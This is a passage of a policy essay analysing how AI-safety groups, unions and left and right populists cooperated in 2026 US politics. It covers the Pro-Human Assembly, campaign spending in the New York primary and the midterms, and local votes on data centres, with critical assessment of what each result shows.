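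Sanders and Bannon both wanted to slow AI down but disagreed about how. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted Trump to act by executive order, because Congress would take too long, and to cut China off from American computer chips. A government might try both the treaty and the chip cutoff, but the cutoff would probably make China less willing to sign. The Assembly could leave this disagreement unresolved because it was not writing a law.

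The harshest attack came from the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026). It accused Sanders and the union leaders of making the "fascist right" respectable by appearing with Bannon and with Amy Kremer of Humans First, an organiser of the 6 January 2021 rally in Washington. It noted that another speaker, Blackburn, had promised to deport immigrants. It also said the Institute depended on the kind of billionaires its speakers denounced, citing $10 million from Musk in 2015 and about $665 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. It argued that the event would confuse Trump's opponents and weaken their resistance.

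The site is hostile to Sanders and union leaders on most subjects, so its reaction is poor evidence of what progressives in general thought. But the complaint about Bannon could also trouble people much closer to the centre. An immigrants' rights group that wanted to restrain AI companies would have had to share a platform with people who wanted to deport its members. This barrier comes from the safety community's wish for allies in both parties, not from its beliefs or manners. Many in that community think they need those allies to pass a law.

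The organisers argued that people could work together on AI without settling their other differences. Their programme, quoted by NPR, called for "centering our common humanity" to keep a space for trust. Javorsky had heard people at New Orleans say that if they got AI wrong, they would not have the luxury of debating other issues. That argument will convince someone who expects a catastrophe soon, but to agree with it, someone whose family faces deportation this year would have to accept the same ranking of harms that many progressives rejected in 2023.

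Weingarten and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, had more immediate aims. Weingarten told Curi that politicians should make safety as important as innovation, and she hoped Democrats especially would say so. Garcia wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI, and refused to accept a weak AI law in exchange for a good social media law. People with aims like these may have had little trouble appearing with Bannon for a day, but they would find it harder to support the same bill as him if his party offered the kind of trade Garcia had ruled out.

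The Assembly brought publicity but no immediate change in policy. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had said that weekend that a moratorium would let China win. Warren supported a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, but several AI company leaders had called for a slowdown only days before, so it is impossible to say what prompted her. Progressive scorn for AI safety continued after the event. A week later, in *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, published in the progressive *American Prospect*, Cooper (2026) complained of "strange nerds distributing imaginary stories on the internet".

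The Pro-Human AI Coalition is separate from the Assembly, although the World Socialist Web Site said it was launched there. The Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents and its own chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann. The Future of Life Institute sits on its steering committee, and one of the Institute's founders co-founded the Coalition. Its membership, which includes the Atlantic Council and an Oxford research group, looks more suited to policy work than protest. It plans to design safer AI systems and work with countries other than the United States and China, among other things. The fact that Bannon and Sanders spoke on the same day is not evidence of how well the Coalition works.

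### The New York primary

In the 2026 elections, safety groups and populists often spent money on the same side without forming an alliance. Their first large test was the Democratic primary in June for a congressional seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on AI safety. Gage counts $21.3 million that groups in favour of AI rules spent on his behalf:

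| Group | Main backers | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | The Public First network, to which Anthropic is a large donor | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency founder | $3.4 million |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and a trading firm | $2.5 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers and teachers' unions | $395,000 |

An affiliate of Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, spent $8.2 million against Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher in a field of eight, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

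The safety side had outspent the industry's super PAC by 2.6 to 1, but that comparison leaves out about $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave to a group supporting Lasher, who had once worked for him. Bloomberg cited no AI-related reason for the donation. Including his money, about $18.2 million went toward defeating Bores or electing Lasher, which made the two sides' spending nearly even.

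The result is also a poor test of whether voters wanted AI rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. A voter who cared only about that issue could have chosen either man. Populists provided less than 2% of the money for Bores, so the campaign is weak evidence about what the two communities can do together. It does show that safety donors and a union-funded group could support the same candidate without first agreeing about Anthropic.

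### Demands and targets in October

By autumn the populists had moved from supporting allied candidates to campaigning against opponents. On 7 October Gold reported on the letter in which Guardrails Action and other progressive groups set out their demands and threatened candidates who would not commit to safety rules. The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, named them as the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles whose challenger was a democratic socialist.

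The group chose the three candidates because Leading the Future had backed them all. Choosing targets by their backer spared the group an argument about which harm mattered most or how each candidate had voted on a particular bill. A safety researcher and a teachers' union could both accept this rule, because both had reason to want politicians to fear taking the industry's money. Including a Democrat also made it harder to dismiss the campaign as ordinary party politics. But a candidate can avoid attack by refusing the money, without promising anything about AI.

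The industry's side was already weakening. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the third quarter, while committees favouring AI rules had become a major source of campaign money.

### The November results

On 3 November Democrats won control of Congress. Gage's account of the races, in the edition published three days later, gives these results:

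| Network | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, supporting Democrats | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | All won |
| Public First, supporting Republicans | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer, Ricketts | Only Ricketts won |
| Leading the Future, in competitive races | Graham, Flint, Buckhout (all Republicans) | All lost |
| Tomorrow Together, opposing | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan (all Republicans) | All lost |
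| Guardrails Alliance, opposing | Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout (Republicans), Gomez (Democrat) | All lost |

The two populist groups are Tomorrow Together, led by two Democratic strategists, and Guardrails Alliance. Gage sums up their record as 11 out of 11. Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so they defeated at most ten people, and possibly none.

The table gives a strong reason to doubt that they did. It contains 15 different Republicans, some with safety money behind them, some with industry money, and some with populist money against them. Fourteen lost. A candidate's party predicts the result far better than the source of the money does. (Leading the Future also spent on safe seats, which its candidates won.)

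Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night. The two populist groups had targeted only seven Republicans running for the House, so Democrats must have gained more than 30 seats where neither group had a target. The targeted candidates might have lost by just as much if nobody had spent any money on AI.

A perfect record looks less impressive given the wave. If ten candidates each had an even chance of losing, all ten would lose about once in a thousand elections, but if each already had a 90% chance of losing, all ten would lose about 35% of the time. A clean sweep is even more likely than that in a wave, because these figures treat the races as independent, and whatever hurts one Republican usually hurts the rest.

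Political groups can make almost any record look good by choosing their races. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC boasted of winning about 92% of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The populists picked competitive seats instead, but a group that attacks Republicans in such seats will have an excellent record in a year when Republicans lose most of them.

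The Ohio Senate race shows how hard it is to isolate one group's effect. White reports that industry super PACs spent $64 million to keep the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, from returning to the Senate, but he beat Husted. Brown was already well known and had held a Senate seat until 2024. Anti-AI advertising, his own reputation, anger at the industry's spending and the national swing all helped him.

A researcher could estimate the effect of the spending by comparing the targeted Republicans with Republicans in similar districts whom the groups did not target. If the targeted ones lost several points more, the campaign probably had an effect. Gomez's defeat is the most interesting result, because a swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain why a Democrat lost to a challenger further to the left. But it is one race, and voters there may have preferred a democratic socialist for reasons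 unrelated to AI.

Opinion polls do not settle how much AI mattered to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a survey from shortly before the vote in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Yet 56% of voters in the exit poll called the issue a crucial or major factor. Both figures can be right, because people can care about data centres and still care more about prices. Around the time of the earlier survey, industry groups were accusing safety groups of preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. After the election, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggested that AI had mattered mainly through other issues, such as the economy and corruption.

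The spending could still matter even if it changed no election results. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency lobby's influence came from politicians' fear of its money, and that its defeats have reduced this fear. Politicians who believe that ten people lost their seats because of industry backing may refuse such backing next time, whether or not they are right.

The results were awkward for the safety community for another reason. The Public First network had deliberately supported both parties, as people who fear polarization recommend. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, so its allies in the new Congress will be more heavily Democratic than it planned. One of the winners was Wiener. Safety groups had first worked with a progressive partner on his bill, SB 1047.

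### The data-centre ballots

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) writes that the measures halted data centres, placed moratoriums on them or banned them outright, and credits the victory to people "united in opposition". In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) found that anger over data centres had also helped Democrats in important races.

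These votes are better evidence of public opinion than the defeat of any candidate, because voters were deciding only about data centres. The votes also crossed party lines, and Gage's September edition had already reported that three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans opposed a data centre near them. But measures reach the ballot mostly in places where people are already angry, so 40 out of 41 overstates opposition in the country as a whole.

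Gage describes this as a victory for left-wing and right-wing populists in which the safety community played no particular part. A safety group may welcome it as a way to slow AI down, but the voters of a small town in Ohio have only decided that a company cannot build there.

### What the cases had in common

The cases differ in ways that affect how much they can teach:

| Case | Shared text | Common opponent | Go-between | Single demand | Result |
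|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A bill | Most large AI companies | Wiener | No, two proposals | Passed, then vetoed |
| State-law ban | An amendment | Supporters of the ban | Sponsors from both parties | Yes | Won 99 to 1, but the threat returned |
| London march | None | AI companies | Organisers of both groups | "Slow down" | About 300 marchers |
| Declaration and Assembly | 33 principles | AI companies | The Future of Life Institute and Sanders | No | Publicity |
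| New York primary | None | The industry's super PAC | None needed | One candidate | Lost by four points |
| Populist targets | None | Industry-backed candidates and other Republicans | None needed | Defeat of named candidates | All lost, in a Democratic wave |
| Data-centre votes | Local measures | Data-centre developers | Varied by town | Yes | Won 40 of 41 |

Every effort had a common opponent, so having one cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed. The two clearest victories, in the Senate and on the local ballots, each had a single demand and a text that people could vote for or against. Both also aimed mainly to stop something. People unite more easily against a proposal than behind one because they don't have to agree on what should replace it.

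Popularity helped but was not enough. Well over half of Californians supported SB 1047, but it failed because the final decision belonged to Governor Newsom, who had friends among its opponents. The local measures did not face that obstacle. The case supports both an organiser's conclusion that coalitions should seek votes that one official cannot overturn and a lobbyist's conclusion that supporters should have spent more time lobbying Newsom.

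Go-betweens mattered most where partners had to meet and agree on wording. Wiener's bill and the New Orleans declaration both needed someone more than one side would listen to. The spending campaigns did not need a go-between because each group could read the list of candidates and act alone. That was convenient, but because the donors have never had to negotiate, they have not tested whether they could keep a promise to one another.

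Most of the progressives in these cases were union leaders, campaigners and politicians. The ethics researchers who had fought with the safety community in 2023 were largely absent. The safety community has therefore found partners on the left mostly by bypassing its oldest critics there, and the complaints about eugenics, race and present harms are still unresolved.

The new Congress will make it harder to leave the remedies vague. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to divide over AI because the many different kinds of Democrat who won agree on little. Opponents of a ban on state laws could vote together for opposite reasons, but anyone drafting a federal law has to decide whether it will pause superintelligence, protect jobs, limit data centres or attempt all three. Building trades unions and data-centre campaigners will want different things from the same clause.
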